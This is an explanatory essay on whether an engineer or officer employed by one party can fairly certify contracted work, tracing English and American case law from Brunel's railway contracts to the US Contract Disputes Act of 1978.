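# Evaluator independence: when a party's own engineer certifies contracted work

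## What a certifier does, and whose side the certifier is on

A certifier is the person named in a contract to decide whether work is acceptable, how much money is due for it, or whether the party doing it may have more time. In building and engineering, this is usually an engineer or an architect. The buyer, who orders and pays for the work, also chooses and pays the certifier. The contractor, who does the work, agrees in advance to be paid what the certifier decides is due. This practice developed during the railway boom of the nineteenth century and is still normal. Other industries have similar arrangements. Boeing's own engineers certify aircraft on behalf of the American regulator, and AI companies judge the safety of their own models. People in construction have long asked why anyone should trust a certifier with ties to one side, and buyers, contractors and courts have tried many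 answers.

The *Fire Station 2 Access and Drainage Construction Agreement* (2021) is an ordinary American example. The parties set a unit price for each item of work and estimated the quantities without guaranteeing them. The contractor applies for payment as the job goes on, and the buyer's engineer processes the applications and determines the actual quantities. Suppose drainpipe costs $90 a metre. If the contractor claims 400 metres and the engineer measures 380, the contractor gets $34,200 instead of $36,000.

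A specimen clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Engineer’s Authority Clause in Contracts* states the engineer's power more bluntly. The engineer, as the buyer's authorised representative, decides the amount, quality and fitness of the work. The contractor has no right to payment for any disputed item until the engineer has decided.

The engineer's formal decision is a certificate. Fenwick Elliott's *Know your position*, a guide by a firm of construction lawyers, describes the main kinds. Interim certificates fix what the buyer owes as the job goes along, and completion certificates confirm that all or part of the work is finished. If the contractor is late, the certifier can extend the deadline or certify that the contractor missed it, which may expose the contractor to fixed damages for delay. A final certificate confirms that the contractor has repaired the defects, and it releases the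 retention, the part of the price the buyer held back until then.

### Two jobs in one person

The same engineer also runs the job for the buyer. *We Need to Talk about the Engineer* (Gillies, 2018), a survey by a New Zealand construction lawyer, sorts the engineer's tasks by role. As the buyer's agent, the engineer gives the contractor instructions, orders variations (changes to the agreed work), consents to subcontractors and can suspend the works. As certifier, the engineer measures and values what the contractor has built, prices the variations, grants extra time and issues the completion certificates. The engineer may simply look after the client when acting as agent, but must treat both sides fairly when certifying. Courts in common-law countries read this duty of fairness into these contracts unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

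An engineer may order the contractor to move a wall while acting as the buyer's agent, and later decide, as certifier, what that work was worth. The conflict is worse if the wall has to move because of the engineer's own design error, and engineers often certify work they designed. In one building contract from Clackamas County, Oregon, a single architecture firm designed the work, represents the buyer and serves as "Engineer". A certifier who grants a claim for their own design error is admitting the error, and Gillies reports another author's suggestion that the admission could endanger the designer's insurance cover.

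It is not always obvious which role the engineer is in. *Update on the revision of NZS 3910* (Wilkie, 2022), written on behalf of the committee revising New Zealand's most widely used construction contract, reports that the old text referred to the engineer at least 130 times, and that on any of those occasions the engineer might have to act impartially, for the buyer, or as administrator of the contract. *3910:2023 in action*, a review of the new edition by the law firm Russell McVeagh, reports that disputes arose when engineers acted as the buyer's representative at moments that called for an independent decision. The committee split the job between a Contract Administrator, who gives the buyer's instructions, and an Independent Certifier, who makes the decisions, though one person may hold both posts. The country's 2025 design-and-build contract keeps the split (*NZS 3916:2025 what's changed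 in the new design and build standard*, 2025).

### Why contractors sign

Contractors agree to this arrangement partly because the buyer has more bargaining power. The buyer writes the terms, and a bidder who strikes out the clause may lose the job to one who leaves it in. But contractors also have better reasons to agree.

One reason to have a party's own engineer certify the work is that the engineer has usually worked on the project since before the contractor arrived and sees the work while it is still visible. A judge who hears the case two years later cannot look at the bottom of a trench that the contractor has filled in.

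Another is speed. Gillies explains that an engineer acting as certifier may normally rely on personal knowledge of the works, make private enquiries and decide without a hearing, and need not give reasons. These would be serious faults in a court, but they allow quick decisions, which are much of the reason for the arrangement when a contractor has wages to pay every month. *The Engineer Is Dead. Long Live the Engineer!* (Charrett, 2010) compares the engineer with newer alternatives, such as dispute boards (panels of independent engineers who know the project) and adjudication (a quick ruling by an outsider that binds the parties for the time being). Both take more time and money than an independent engineer's determination, and both tend to bring in lawyers earlier. Most contractors can also contest a certificate afterwards, so they are often agreeing only that payment will follow the engineer's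 figure until any dispute is resolved.

Finally, a contractor can raise its bid to cover the risk. Suppose a bidder needs $1,000,000 for a job and expects the buyer's engineer to certify 3 per cent less than the work is worth. The bidder can ask for about $1,031,000 to break even. If every bidder does the same, the buyer pays a higher tender price and gains nothing from the engineer's severity. Bidders can only allow for a bias they can foresee, so they have a reason to look into the certifier before signing. FMB, a British builders' federation, gives its members a checklist for finding out whether a particular contract administrator is willing and able to do the job. Even an allowance that is right on average will not protect a small firm from one very low certificate in a month when it has to pay its suppliers.

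The usual argument for having one person do everything is that a separate certifier would have to learn the design, which costs the buyer more. Gillies answers that this saving matters less on large projects, and that the disputes that arise when a contractor loses confidence in the engineer cost far more. That seems right for jobs that go wrong, but on the many small jobs that go smoothly, a separate certifier only adds a fee.

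### First, second and third parties

Outside construction there is a standard vocabulary for the position of an evaluator. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), from the two main international standards bodies, defines three kinds of evaluation by the evaluator's relation to the thing evaluated:

- **First-party:** the person or organisation that provides the thing, or that is itself under evaluation, does the evaluating.
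- **Second-party:** the evaluator has a "user interest" in the thing, as a purchaser does.
- **Third-party:** the evaluator is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

The same labels are now common for tests of AI models. ISO/IEC warn against confusing these labels with the legal parties to a contract.

The buyer's engineer is a second-party evaluator. An outside consulting firm is also second-party if it acts for the buyer and under the buyer's control. Likewise, a consultant who audits a manufacturer on the manufacturer's behalf and under its control is a first-party evaluator, even if the two companies are legally separate. Regulators who apply consumer-protection law are also among the examples of second-party evaluators, because they represent users.

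An engineer who also designed the work is harder to classify, because ISO/IEC list designers among first-party evaluators. It seems sensible to apply the label to the activity rather than the person, so the same engineer can be a first-party evaluator in one task and a second-party evaluator in another. Checking whether the contractor poured the concrete properly is second-party evaluation, but deciding whether cracks in the concrete come from bad pouring or a bad drawing is partly first-party, because the engineer is also judging their own design.

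SIST's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the Slovenian edition of the same standard, reserves "certification" for third parties and calls a first party's statement a "declaration". It has no special word for a second party's statement. An engineer's certificate under a building contract is therefore not certification in the ISO/IEC sense, and a reader who takes the word "certificate" as a sign of independence will be misled.

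### Which way each evaluator leans

We can guess the direction of an evaluator's error from the evaluator's position. A buyer's engineer is tempted to certify too little money and too little extra time. Every dollar left off a certificate stays, at least for now, with the engineer's client, who may have more work to give out next year. The pressure is more personal for an engineer on the buyer's staff. Charrett points out that a government engineer's promotion, and perhaps even a pension, can depend on finishing projects within budget.

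A maker's own engineer has the opposite temptation, which is to pass products that should fail, because the employer earns money when a product passes and loses money when it fails.

There is some testimony that the buyer's engineer does favour the buyer. Gillies says contractors commonly complain that engineers undervalue payments and extensions of time, and BRANZ's *NZS 3910 review need to know* (2023), an article for the New Zealand building trade, says "there is often bias" in engineers' decisions. Neither gives figures, and contractors have their own reasons for finding a valuation low. Russell McVeagh, who act mainly for buyers, report that they have not seen the buyer's payment of the certifier's fees cause a significant problem. These are all impressions from people with clients, and they are much better evidence that suspicion of bias is widespread than of how large the bias is.

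The usual direction of bias can also reverse. A buyer who badly wants to move in has a reason to hope for an early completion certificate, even if the work has defects. An engineer judging his or her own design is tempted to pass it, just as a manufacturer's engineer would be.

The two errors differ in how soon the people they harm notice them. When a buyer's engineer certifies too little, the contractor has records of the work, sees the shortfall as soon as the certificate arrives and has every reason to object. When a maker's engineer passes too much, the buyers, users or passers-by who lose out were not there when the engineer decided, and they may find out only when the thing breaks. Bias towards the buyer should therefore cause many disputes, while bias towards the maker may cause hardly any for years, so a lack of disputes is weaker evidence that a maker's engineer is impartial.

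### Independent, impartial, final

People who argue about certifiers often run three questions together.

Independence concerns the evaluator's position. An evaluator is independent if no party with a stake in the result employs, pays, chose or can remove them. ISO/IEC described independence more briefly as freedom from another's "control or authority".

Impartiality concerns the evaluator's conduct, and means deciding on the merits regardless of who the employer is. ISO/IEC define it as objectivity about the outcome, and add that objectivity can mean freedom from bias or freedom from conflicts of interest. Only the first meaning fits building contracts, because the buyer's engineer has a conflict of interest from the day of appointment and must still decide without bias.

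Whether the decision is final depends on how far a court, an arbitrator or some other reviewer can reopen it. The answers to the other two questions don't determine this, and most combinations of the three answers occur in everyday life.

| Who decides | Independent? | Must be impartial? | Final? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diner deciding how much to tip | No | No | Yes |
| A landlord proposing deductions from a deposit, which the tenant can contest | No | No | No |
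| A teacher marking her own pupils' coursework, with a right to a re-mark | No | Yes | No |
| A father refereeing his daughter's football match | No | Yes | Yes |
| An outside examiner whose marks a pupil can appeal | Yes | Yes | No |
| A referee whom the league appoints and pays | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A building certifier's decisions are usually either initial or final, and sometimes one contract provides for both. An architect's agreement on file with Cass County, North Dakota, uses wording from the American Institute of Architects that bars the architect from showing partiality to either side. The architect's decisions on claims between buyer and contractor are only initial, but those on "aesthetic effect" are final if they fit the intent of the contract documents.

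The parties can also agree to remove the engineer's duty of impartiality. Charrett quotes the Hong Kong government's 1999 standard civil engineering contract, which allows the buyer to require that the engineer clear a decision with the buyer first and follow the buyer's direction if it objects. The tender documents must disclose any such requirement, so bidders at least know that the buyer may control the engineer's decision.

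New Zealand's Independent Certifier must decide fairly and impartially, but is not independent under the definition above because the buyer makes the appointment and pays the fees. Gillies, writing before the split, had proposed going further and having the buyer and contractor appoint the certifier together, under a three-way agreement that would let the contractor sue over a careless certificate. Ordinarily the contractor has no contract with the engineer and can rarely sue. One objection, made in a leading textbook on building contracts, is that engineers would then be "shot at by both sides" and would pay more for insurance. Gillies thinks this worry is overstated, since the industry already accepts joint appointments of adjudicators and dispute boards.

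Getting the other two answers wrong does more harm when the certifier's decision is final. Texas Contractor, a trade magazine, describes clauses that make the decision of the buyer's own engineer final and binding, and Texas courts enforce them. A contractor can overturn such a decision only by showing partiality, fraud, misconduct or gross error, and the magazine's contributors had never seen a contractor succeed. An honest mistake is not one of those grounds. Fenwick Elliott explain that in English practice, too, even an obvious mistake does not normally invalidate a certificate. Gross negligence can, and they give a textbook's example of a certifier who declares a three-storey building complete when the contractor has built only two of the storeys.

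## A railway's engineer and a shipowner's president as certifiers (1854 to 1947)

In March 1836 the Great Western Railway gave the builder William Ranger the contract for a stone bridge over the Avon at Bristol. In May he signed another, for embankments, bridges, culverts and masonry a few miles away at Keynsham. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the company's engineer, had designed the works, and he and Ranger both signed the drawings. While the work was in progress, Brunel's decisions bound Ranger. If the company found Ranger's work unsatisfactory, it could seize his plant and finish the job itself.

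Ranger fell behind. In 1838, when shareholders had expected the line to open, the company declared his work unsatisfactory, took plant that he valued at £70,000 and carried on without him. He sued, saying the company had deceived him about the rock. He had expected sandstone but met Pennant stone, which is harder to cut. He also objected that Brunel owned shares in the company, which Ranger had not known when he took the contract.

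Antiques Trade Gazette's *Brunel and an older form of Great Western rail frustration* describes two of Brunel's letters from that summer that later came up for auction. On 30 July 1838, Brunel wrote about serving notice on Ranger, who was also working on the Reading section, and considered which date would be most advantageous. Two days later he wrote about Ranger's acceptance of the notice. A company's agent would ordinarily plan this way, but Brunel was also judging how well Ranger had performed. The auctioneer added that Brunel was notorious for underpaying contractors, but the auctioneer was selling the letters and may not be a reliable source.

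### The Lord Chancellor's canal shares

Ranger's objection reached the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, in 1854. His lawyers had a very strong recent precedent, the court's own decision in *Dimes v. The Proprietors of the Grand Junction Canal* (1852).

William Dimes bought the manor of Rickmansworth in 1831. He then claimed some strips of land under the canal, arguing that a sale in 1797 had not given the canal company full legal title to them. After winning possession, he put a bar across the canal and threw in a large quantity of bricks. The company sued, and the Vice-Chancellor, a judge, found in its favour. Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor and the most senior judge in England, upheld that order on appeal. Dimes had not known that Cottenham owned several thousand pounds' worth of shares in the canal company.

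The Lords set aside Cottenham's decree. Lord Campbell said that no one could suppose the shares had influenced Cottenham "in the remotest degree", but he relied on the maxim that no man may be a judge in his own cause, which he applied to any cause in which the judge has an interest. He also wanted lower courts to learn from the case to avoid even the appearance of such an influence. The shares were enough to disqualify Cottenham, and an online law digest entry, *Dimes v Proprietors of Grand Junction Canal and others*, points out that the Lords did not ask whether a reasonable man would have thought him biased. Dimes gained little from his victory, because the Lords then considered the Vice-Chancellor's order themselves and confirmed it.

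Canal shares had disqualified a Lord Chancellor whom nobody suspected of bias, so Ranger naturally argued that railway shares should disqualify an engineer.

### Why Brunel's shares made no difference

Lord Cranworth, by then Lord Chancellor, accepted the rule about judges but held that it did not apply to Brunel. A litigant is entitled to an impartial judge, but Ranger's contract left questions that arose during the works to the company's engineer. Cranworth considered this the same as leaving them to the company, which could act only through somebody. Nobody had presented Brunel to Ranger as impartial, so learning that Brunel had money in the company took away nothing Ranger had been promised.

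In *North Lebanon Railroad v. McGrann* (1859), a Pennsylvania court discussed Ranger's contract alongside one under which a railway's chief engineer decided the contractors' claims, whoever held the post at the time. The court recognised that a new chief engineer might have supervised far less of the work than his predecessors, but said that fitness was "at most but a minor consideration". The company's right to have one of its own officers decide claims was doubtless an advantage, but the contractors had conceded it. This reasoning weakens one of the usual arguments for having a party's engineer certify the work, that the engineer has watched the job from the start. In 1895 Taft, a federal judge and later president, still cited Ranger's case among his authorities for holding a contractor to the engineer's figure unless there was fraud or an obvious mistake.

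The Lords seem to have been right on the narrow point. Ranger could have answered that he had accepted a salaried engineer and got a part-owner, but Brunel's hidden shareholding probably added little to his known reasons to favour the company. If Brunel had owned one share in every five hundred and had struck £1,000 off what Ranger was owed, his portion of the saving would have been £2. His post and his standing with the directors, both of which Ranger knew about, were surely worth far more to him.

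Cranworth's wider reasoning is harder to accept. If Brunel's decisions were the company's own, the directors could have told him what to decide, and Ranger would have had no ground for complaint. A contractor who agrees to let an engineer measure his work surely expects the engineer to measure it himself, even if he also expects the measurements to be slightly ungenerous.

English judges did not excuse every hidden interest. In *Kemp v Rose* (1858), the architect had privately assured the owner that the building would not cost more than a certain sum. Because the builder did not know this, the court refused to hold him to the architect's certificate. If the architect had promised £5,000 and the work was worth £5,600, he would have had to break his word to the owner or certify £600 less than the builder was due. A builder can expect the owner's architect to lean somewhat towards the owner,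 but he has no reason to expect that the architect has already capped the builder's pay.

### The architect who took instructions

*Hickman v Roberts* (1913) concerned the buyer's conduct rather than the certifier's interests. The builders could not get paid until the architect certified what was due. When they pressed him for a certificate, he wrote back that they had better see his clients, because he could not issue one against their instructions, whatever his private opinion might be.

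The architect's letter was very damaging because in it he told the builders that the contract called for his opinion, that he had one, and that the owners had stopped him from giving it.

Under the clause, the owners owed nothing until the architect certified, and the builders could not dispute the figure he certified. The House of Lords held that the owners had lost both protections. The builders could recover what they were owed without a proper certificate, and the figure that the architect eventually certified did not bind them. The owners therefore had to argue over the value of the work in court, which the clause was meant to prevent.

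The principle also applies outside building. In law, a "condition precedent" is an event that must happen before someone has to pay. Suppose a man agrees to pay for a delivery of coal once his housekeeper has signed for it. If he takes the coal but forbids her to sign, he can't use the missing signature to avoid paying. The builders had agreed to accept the architect's judgement, and the owners had replaced it with their own, so the builders did not need to show that the architect was corrupt or that his figures were wrong.

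This is hard to reconcile with what Cranworth had said about Brunel. If a certifier is in effect the buyer, the buyer can hardly be blamed for giving the certifier orders. The wording of the two contracts may explain some of the difference. But the Lords in 1913 clearly thought that an architect whom the owner paid could still owe the builders an opinion of his own.

The rule's practical weakness is that someone has to prove the interference. These builders could do so with the architect's own letter. An architect who gives the buyer what it wants without being asked leaves no such letter. The rule therefore works best against careless buyers and does little about an architect who favours the buyer out of habit or in hope of the next commission.

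### Dr Telfer's certificate

In the third dispute, usually called *Panamena v Leyland* after the law report of 1947, the certifier was also the head of the buyer's company. The headnote to the House of Lords' *Frederick Leyland & Co., Ltd. v. Compania Panamena Europea Navegacion, Limitada* (1946) gives the background. During the Second World War, Dr Telfer bought a damaged ship on behalf of another man and registered it under a Panamanian company. Telfer and his wife were the company's only directors, but a power of attorney gave the other man full control. A London firm repaired the ship under a licence from the Ministry of War Transport, which made an agreement with the repairers and the owners. The owners got all rights in the ship and became responsible for the repair costs.

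Clause 6 of the agreement let the owners send their surveyor to inspect the ship, examine the materials and generally supervise the repairs. Clause 7 dealt with payment, which depended on two certificates:

- The owners' surveyor had to certify that the work "has been satisfactorily carried out".
- The Ministry's Costs Investigation Branch had to certify the amount due. Its figure was final, except for errors visible on the face of the certificate.

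The agreement entitled the repairers to be paid what they spent. A firm paid this way has little reason to economise, so clause 7 assigned the Ministry's investigators to check the bills.

The investigators issued their certificate, but Telfer refused to issue his. He had asked the repairers for information and documents and had not received all of them, as Jackson recounts in *Scheldebouw BV v. St. James Homes (Grosvenor Dock) Ltd*, a 2006 judgment about a buyer that appointed itself certifier. Telfer wanted this material because he believed he could refuse a certificate for perfectly good repairs if he thought they had cost too much.

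The Court of Appeal and the House of Lords both held that Telfer had misread his task. His certificate was about the quality of the repairs, and he didn't need the documents to judge that. The layout of clause 7 supports this reading. Suppose the Ministry's investigators had approved £10,000 and Telfer thought £8,000 would have been enough. If he could withhold his certificate on that ground, he could hold up the whole £10,000 until the repairers agreed to take less, and the investigators' "final" figure would have been open to negotiation.

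Neither court held that Telfer's position disqualified him. Lord Thankerton, giving the main speech in the Lords, separated Telfer's two jobs. Under clause 6 Telfer inspected and advised, but the owners' opinion was decisive. Under clause 7 the surveyor's own opinion was decisive, and it "should be an independent one". The repairers had agreed to let one man do both jobs, so they could not demand someone as detached as an arbitrator, who has no other duty to either side. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Scott had said that Telfer had to act "with scrupulous independence of both parties" and that the repairers had obviously approved his appointment. As Jackson put it, Telfer had a duty to act independently even though he was not an independent person.

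This is a lot to ask of a company's president, who as a director had reason to want the company to hold back money. The courts could be relaxed about his conflict of interest partly because they had read Telfer's task so narrowly. He decided only whether the repairs were sound, which another surveyor could check. The Ministry decided the price, where his interest was strongest. A certifier who represents the buyer is less dangerous if he judges only the quality of the work and somebody else decides what it costs.

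The repairers still had no certificate, and clause 7 made one a condition of payment, as the owners argued. But Telfer had refused to consider certifying until he got something the contract did not require, and the owners had supported his demand. Lord Thankerton held that their support released the repairers from the need to get a certificate. Owners who know that their surveyor has misunderstood his job are expected to correct him, and these owners could hardly claim not to know what Telfer was doing, since he was their president.

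During the trial the repairers added an allegation that Telfer was colluding with the owners or acting under their influence, but the ruling about the certificate does not depend on it. A surveyor who misunderstands his task in good faith still leaves the contractor unpaid, and an owner who takes advantage of that mistake prevents a proper certificate as much as one who gives the surveyor orders. The repairers also had no other way to challenge the surveyor's refusal, since, as Scott pointed out, the contract had no arbitration clause. If the missing certificate had been a complete defence, Telfer's mistake would have cost them the whole unpaid balance.

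### What the contractor has agreed to

In these cases, courts tolerated dependence that the contractor knew about, but not interference. They seem to have objected to a hidden interest when it gave people a different sort of decision-maker from the one they had been led to expect. Dimes was entitled to a neutral judge, but his judge was a shareholder. The builder in *Kemp v Rose* expected the owner's architect and got a man who had promised the owner a maximum price. Ranger expected the company's man, which Brunel was with or without his shares, and Ranger lost even though the shares had been hidden.

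Interference by the buyer is objectionable for a similar reason. The contractor has agreed to be bound by the opinion of a particular person, who may well lean towards the buyer, and the buyer then substitutes an opinion the contractor never agreed to accept. By 1974, when the House of Lords decided *Sutcliffe v. Thackrah and others*, Lord Reid could treat the owner's own contract with the architect as implicitly requiring the architect to decide fairly between owner and contractor.

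All of this rests on consent, and a contractor may have had very little choice. The Pennsylvania court defended the railway's advantage as "usual in such contracts". In the House of Lords case *Midland Great Western Railway of Ireland v Johnson and Another* (1858), another such contract made the company's chief engineer "sole judge" of whether the contractors were keeping its rolling stock in good order. A usual term would not have surprised the contractor, but a contractor who disliked it at one railway would probably have met it again at the next.

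A New York court came close to making bargaining power part of the test in *Sweet v. Morrison* (1889). It said that courts look closely at an arbitrator whose relation to one party might sway "even an honest man", or words very near to that, but it enforced the clause and observed that the parties "stood upon an equal footing". Ranger's case is a poor guide to what a court would do if the parties were unequal, since he was an established builder of docks and other large works and owned a great deal of equipment. He could probably have turned down the railway, or at least asked about Brunel's shares, whereas a man with a dozen labourers and no other work in sight could have done neither.

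The best argument that a weaker contractor consents to a clause he can't change is that he can still raise his bid to allow for it. Disclosure therefore matters, because a bidder can't allow for a promise made in private. Interference is wrong for a similar reason. If a builder raises his price by 3 per cent because he expects a strict architect, and the owner then orders the architect to certify nothing, the owner takes far more than he paid for.

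But this defence is weakest for the contractors who most need it, because a firm desperate for work may leave out the allowance to win the job. Even a firm that includes it knows only that the engineer is dependent, and has to guess how much that will cost.

For such firms, consent seems a good enough reason to let the buyer's engineer decide first, but a much weaker reason to make the decision final. Modern English judges have moved in this direction. Jackson quotes Lord Hoffmann, who said in a late-1990s case that an architect employed by the owner "can hardly be called independent". Hoffmann would not readily assume that a contractor had agreed to challenge such a person's decisions only for bad faith or excess of power, though he acknowledged older instances. On this approach, the contractor's consent still counts, but a court wants clear words before it concludes that the contractor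 gave up the right to challenge decisions on other grounds.

Clear contract wording can also be used against the contractor, as in the Hong Kong government's 1999 contract, which openly gave the buyer power to direct the engineer. If consent is the whole justification, a contractor who signs such a contract can't complain when the buyer uses that power, because the contract disclosed it. Contractors are least able to refuse such a clause when many bidders are competing for the buyer's work.

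## When the United States government's own officers had the last word (1878 to 1978)

American government contracts often sent disputes to one of the government's own officers and stated clearly that the officer's decision was final. English judges now usually treat a building certificate as provisional, and would want wording this clear before treating it as final. Between 1878 and 1978, the Supreme Court and Congress gave several different answers on whether a contractor could have a court reopen such an officer's decision.

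### Forty-one miles to Fort Larned

In January 1870 a haulier named Kihlberg agreed to carry military and other government stores from the Kansas Pacific Railway to army posts in Kansas, Colorado, Texas, New Mexico and the Indian Territory. The government paid him by weight and distance. The contract let the army's chief quartermaster, the officer in charge of supplies and transport, set the distances, with the only limit being the length of the usual route.

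The quartermaster calculated Kihlberg's pay using a distance of 41 miles from Fort Hays to Fort Larned. Drake was chief justice of the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the federal government. He put the distance at more than 47 miles in a straight line and two miles more by road. Kihlberg therefore went unpaid for about a sixth of the journey. When Kihlberg's agent objected, the quartermaster wrote to officers at Fort Hays and said he was satisfied with his original figures. Drake called the decision wrong but held that it bound Kihlberg, just as an overestimate would have bound the government.

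The Supreme Court agreed in *Kihlberg v. United States* (1878). The parties had chosen the quartermaster to fix the distances, so a court could set his figures aside only for one of these reasons:

- fraud
- a mistake so gross that it "would necessarily imply bad faith"
- a failure to exercise an honest judgement

Justice Harlan, who wrote the opinion, pointed out that the contract did not say how to measure a distance. The quartermaster might have used a straight line, the hauliers' usual route or the road on which troops marched. But none of these could have produced 41 miles, which was less than the straight-line distance. The Court knew that the quartermaster's figures were too low by this measure, but thought the gap too small to suggest dishonesty. The test therefore protected an officer even when he was certainly wrong, unless his error was extreme.

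Contractors occasionally met the test. In *Ripley v. United States* (1912), the Court of Claims had found that the government's agent made a gross mistake and acted in bad faith, and the Supreme Court let the contractor recover his losses. The Court added that an agent whose decision is conclusive must judge reasonably and with due regard to both sides.

### A taxiway outside the boundary

By the 1940s, Article 15 of the government's standard contract sent disputes to the "contracting officer", the official who makes and administers the contract. The contractor could appeal to the head of the department, whose decision was final. The article covered questions of fact, such as how much earth a contractor had moved, but not questions of law, such as what the contract meant.

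In April 1942 J. W. Moorman & Son agreed to grade the site of an aircraft assembly plant in Oklahoma City for 24 cents a cubic yard. In June the contracting officer ordered the firm to also grade a taxiway outside the site, on a neighbouring airfield. The firm did the work under protest and asked for 84 cents a yard. The officer refused, mainly because the extra area was marked in red pencil on a drawing that he said the firm had received before it bid.

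The government later conceded that the firm had never received that drawing, as the Court of Claims recorded in *Moorman v. United States* (1949). A board hearing the firm's appeal for the Secretary of War had rejected the claim without discussing the drawing, although it overruled the officer about a separate road. The court decided the taxiway was extra work. Grading almost 300,000 cubic yards had cost the firm about $158,000 before overheads and profit, but the contract price for that quantity was about $72,000. The court allowed 59.3 cents a yard.

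The Supreme Court reversed this in *United States v. Moorman* (1950), without deciding who was right about the taxiway or mentioning the red-pencilled drawing. The Court relied on another clause, in the specifications, which made the department head's decision "final and binding" whenever a contractor claimed that work lay outside the contract. It held that this decision was final on questions of both fact and law. Justice Black said that people competent to make a contract are competent to agree on who will settle their disputes, and that only the legislature should take away that freedom.

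Under Kihlberg's clause, a quartermaster who got a distance wrong could cost a haulier some of his mileage pay. Moorman's clause was much more dangerous to a contractor because it let an officer decide which work the contract covered, and so add work the contractor had never priced. The Court of Claims had worried that if the firm could not rely on the written boundaries of the site, the only limit on its work would be whatever the government said it had intended.

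### What counted as fraud

Five months after this defeat, in *Great Lakes Dredge & Dock Co. v. United States* (1950), the Court of Claims still treated an official decision as open to challenge if it was arbitrary and capricious. It also set aside a decision against the builders of the Vallecito Dam in southern Colorado, calling the department head's finding "arbitrary", "capricious" and "grossly erroneous".

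The government appealed, and in *United States v. Wunderlich* (1951) the Supreme Court held that none of those words was enough. A contractor had to allege and prove fraud, which Justice Minton defined as "conscious wrongdoing, an intention to cheat or be dishonest". He relied on *Ripley*, which he read as equating a gross mistake that implies bad faith with fraud.

Under the 1878 test, a large enough error could defeat a decision because of what it implied about the officer. After 1951, a contractor seemed to need proof of what the officer had intended. Such proof is hard to get, since few officials will put it in a letter, as the architect did in *Hickman v Roberts*.

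Three justices dissented. Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Reed, accepted that the government might deserve to win this case but said the rule "makes a tyrant out of every contracting officer". The rule protected officers who were stubborn, negligent or incompetent, as long as they were not dishonest.

Justice Jackson's dissent was narrower and seems the stronger of the two. He agreed that parties can let one of themselves decide their disputes. But he argued that someone who bargains to be the judge in his own case takes on an implied duty to do justice, much as a lawyer owes a duty to a client who depends on him. Jackson would have kept the exception for gross mistakes, even those caused by negligence, prejudice or too much zeal for the department. "Men are more often bribed by their loyalties and ambitions than by money," he wrote. If he was right, Minton's definition covered the rare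 official who sets out to cheat but not the much more common one who sincerely believes that his department is always right.

### Congress changes the rule twice

Minton had said that anyone who found the fraud standard too narrow should take it up with Congress. Congress responded in 1954 with the Wunderlich Act. According to an opinion in *S&E Contractors Inc v. United States* (1972), the General Accounting Office, the government's auditor, drafted the Act, and contractors and the government's purchasing agencies supported it. The auditor had its own interest in the Act, because its head feared that the 1951 ruling would limit his power to scrutinise departments' decisions.

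The first section, which the U.S. Code (2009) reproduces, stopped the government from using a contract clause to limit court review to cases of fraud. A court could also set aside a decision that was capricious, arbitrary or so grossly erroneous as to imply bad faith, or that lacked "substantial evidence". Broadly, substantial evidence means enough for a reasonable person to reach the same conclusion, even if the judge would not have reached it. The second section, which appears in the Code as *Contract provisions making decisions final on questions of law* (2000), banned clauses that made an official's decision final on a question of law, so the government could no longer rely on a clause like Moorman's to protect an official's misreading of the contract.

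On questions of fact, however, the department's view still prevailed if the evidence reasonably supported either side. The government could also be more tightly bound than the contractor, because the Supreme Court held in 1972 that the Act gave the Justice Department no right to appeal when an agency decided in a contractor's favour.

The *Contract Disputes Act of 1978* went much further. The contracting officer still decides first, and must now give written reasons. A contractor who disagrees can then choose between two routes:

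- **A board.** Within 90 days, the contractor can appeal to a board of contract appeals, normally within the agency that made the contract.
- **A court.** Within twelve months, the contractor can sue in the Court of Claims (now the Court of Federal Claims), which hears the claim "de novo", meaning afresh. No contract term can take this right away.

If the contractor does neither in time, the officer's decision becomes final.

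The boards are only partly independent. Under the 1978 Act an agency could set up its own board, and the agency's head chose the chairman from the board's members. But members had to work full-time, have no conflicting duties and have at least five years' experience of public contract law. Agencies also had to appoint them the same way they appointed officials who heard other administrative cases. A board member who has never met the contractor or run the job has much less to defend than the officer. Congress later moved most civilian agencies' disputes to a single Civilian Board, whose members have the same protection against removal as administrative law judges, as the U.S. Code's *Contract Disputes* (2017) sets out.

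An appeal also carries a risk for the contractor. In *BES Design Build LLC* (2017), a contractor asked the Civilian Board to order the agency to pay the amounts the contracting officer had already allowed. The Board held that the officer's decision, once appealed, does not bind the agency either. A contractor who is awarded half of a claim and appeals for the rest can therefore end up with less than half.

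### One decision under four standards

Suppose a contractor excavates rock for an army road at $10 a cubic yard. Its surveys show 10,000 cubic yards, but the contracting officer allows only 8,000 and the department head upholds him. This leaves the contractor $20,000 short. The contract makes such decisions final on every question. Whether a court will interfere depends on the year and on why the officer chose 8,000.

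| Why the officer allowed 8,000 | *Kihlberg* (1878) | *Wunderlich* (1951) | Wunderlich Act (1954) | Contract Disputes Act (1978), if the contractor sues in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two competent surveys disagreed, and he believed the lower one | Stands | Stands | Stands | Court decides afresh |
| He copied an old estimate by mistake, and no other evidence supports it | Probably stands | Stands | Court can overturn it | Court decides afresh |
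| He disliked the contractor and refused to look at its surveys | Court can overturn it | Probably stands | Court can overturn it | Court decides afresh |
| He misread the contract and left out boulders that it counts as rock | Probably stands | Stands | Court can overturn it | Court decides afresh |
| He knew that 10,000 was right and cut it to save his department money | Court can overturn it | Court can overturn it | Court can overturn it | Court decides afresh |

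The copied estimate would probably stand under the 1878 test because a shortfall of a fifth is not much worse than the one Kihlberg had to accept on the road to Fort Larned. The misreading of the contract would stand in 1951 because *Moorman* allowed the parties to agree that decisions on questions of law would be final.

The contractor can still lose under the 1978 Act. A judge who hears the case of the two surveys afresh may also believe the lower one. If the contractor goes to a board instead and the board believes the lower survey, a court will probably leave that finding alone, because the Act gives a board's findings of fact much the same protection that departments' findings had in 1954. Congress took deference away from the officer who ran the job and gave some of it to the boards, which are further removed from the work.

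### Was finality worth having?

The government's main argument for finality was that it saved time and money. In *Moorman*, the Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, complained that the Court of Claims was undermining a policy of settling disputes without expensive litigation. Harlan had made a similar point in 1878, and he thought finality also helped contractors because lawsuits over distances could ruin them.

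But finality was not needed to keep the work moving. Article 15 required the contractor to continue as directed during a dispute, and the 1978 Act allows similar clauses. A builder can finish a dam on the officer's terms and argue about the price later. Finality does end the argument about price, which is a real benefit, though perhaps not to a contractor who has just lost $86,000 on a taxiway.

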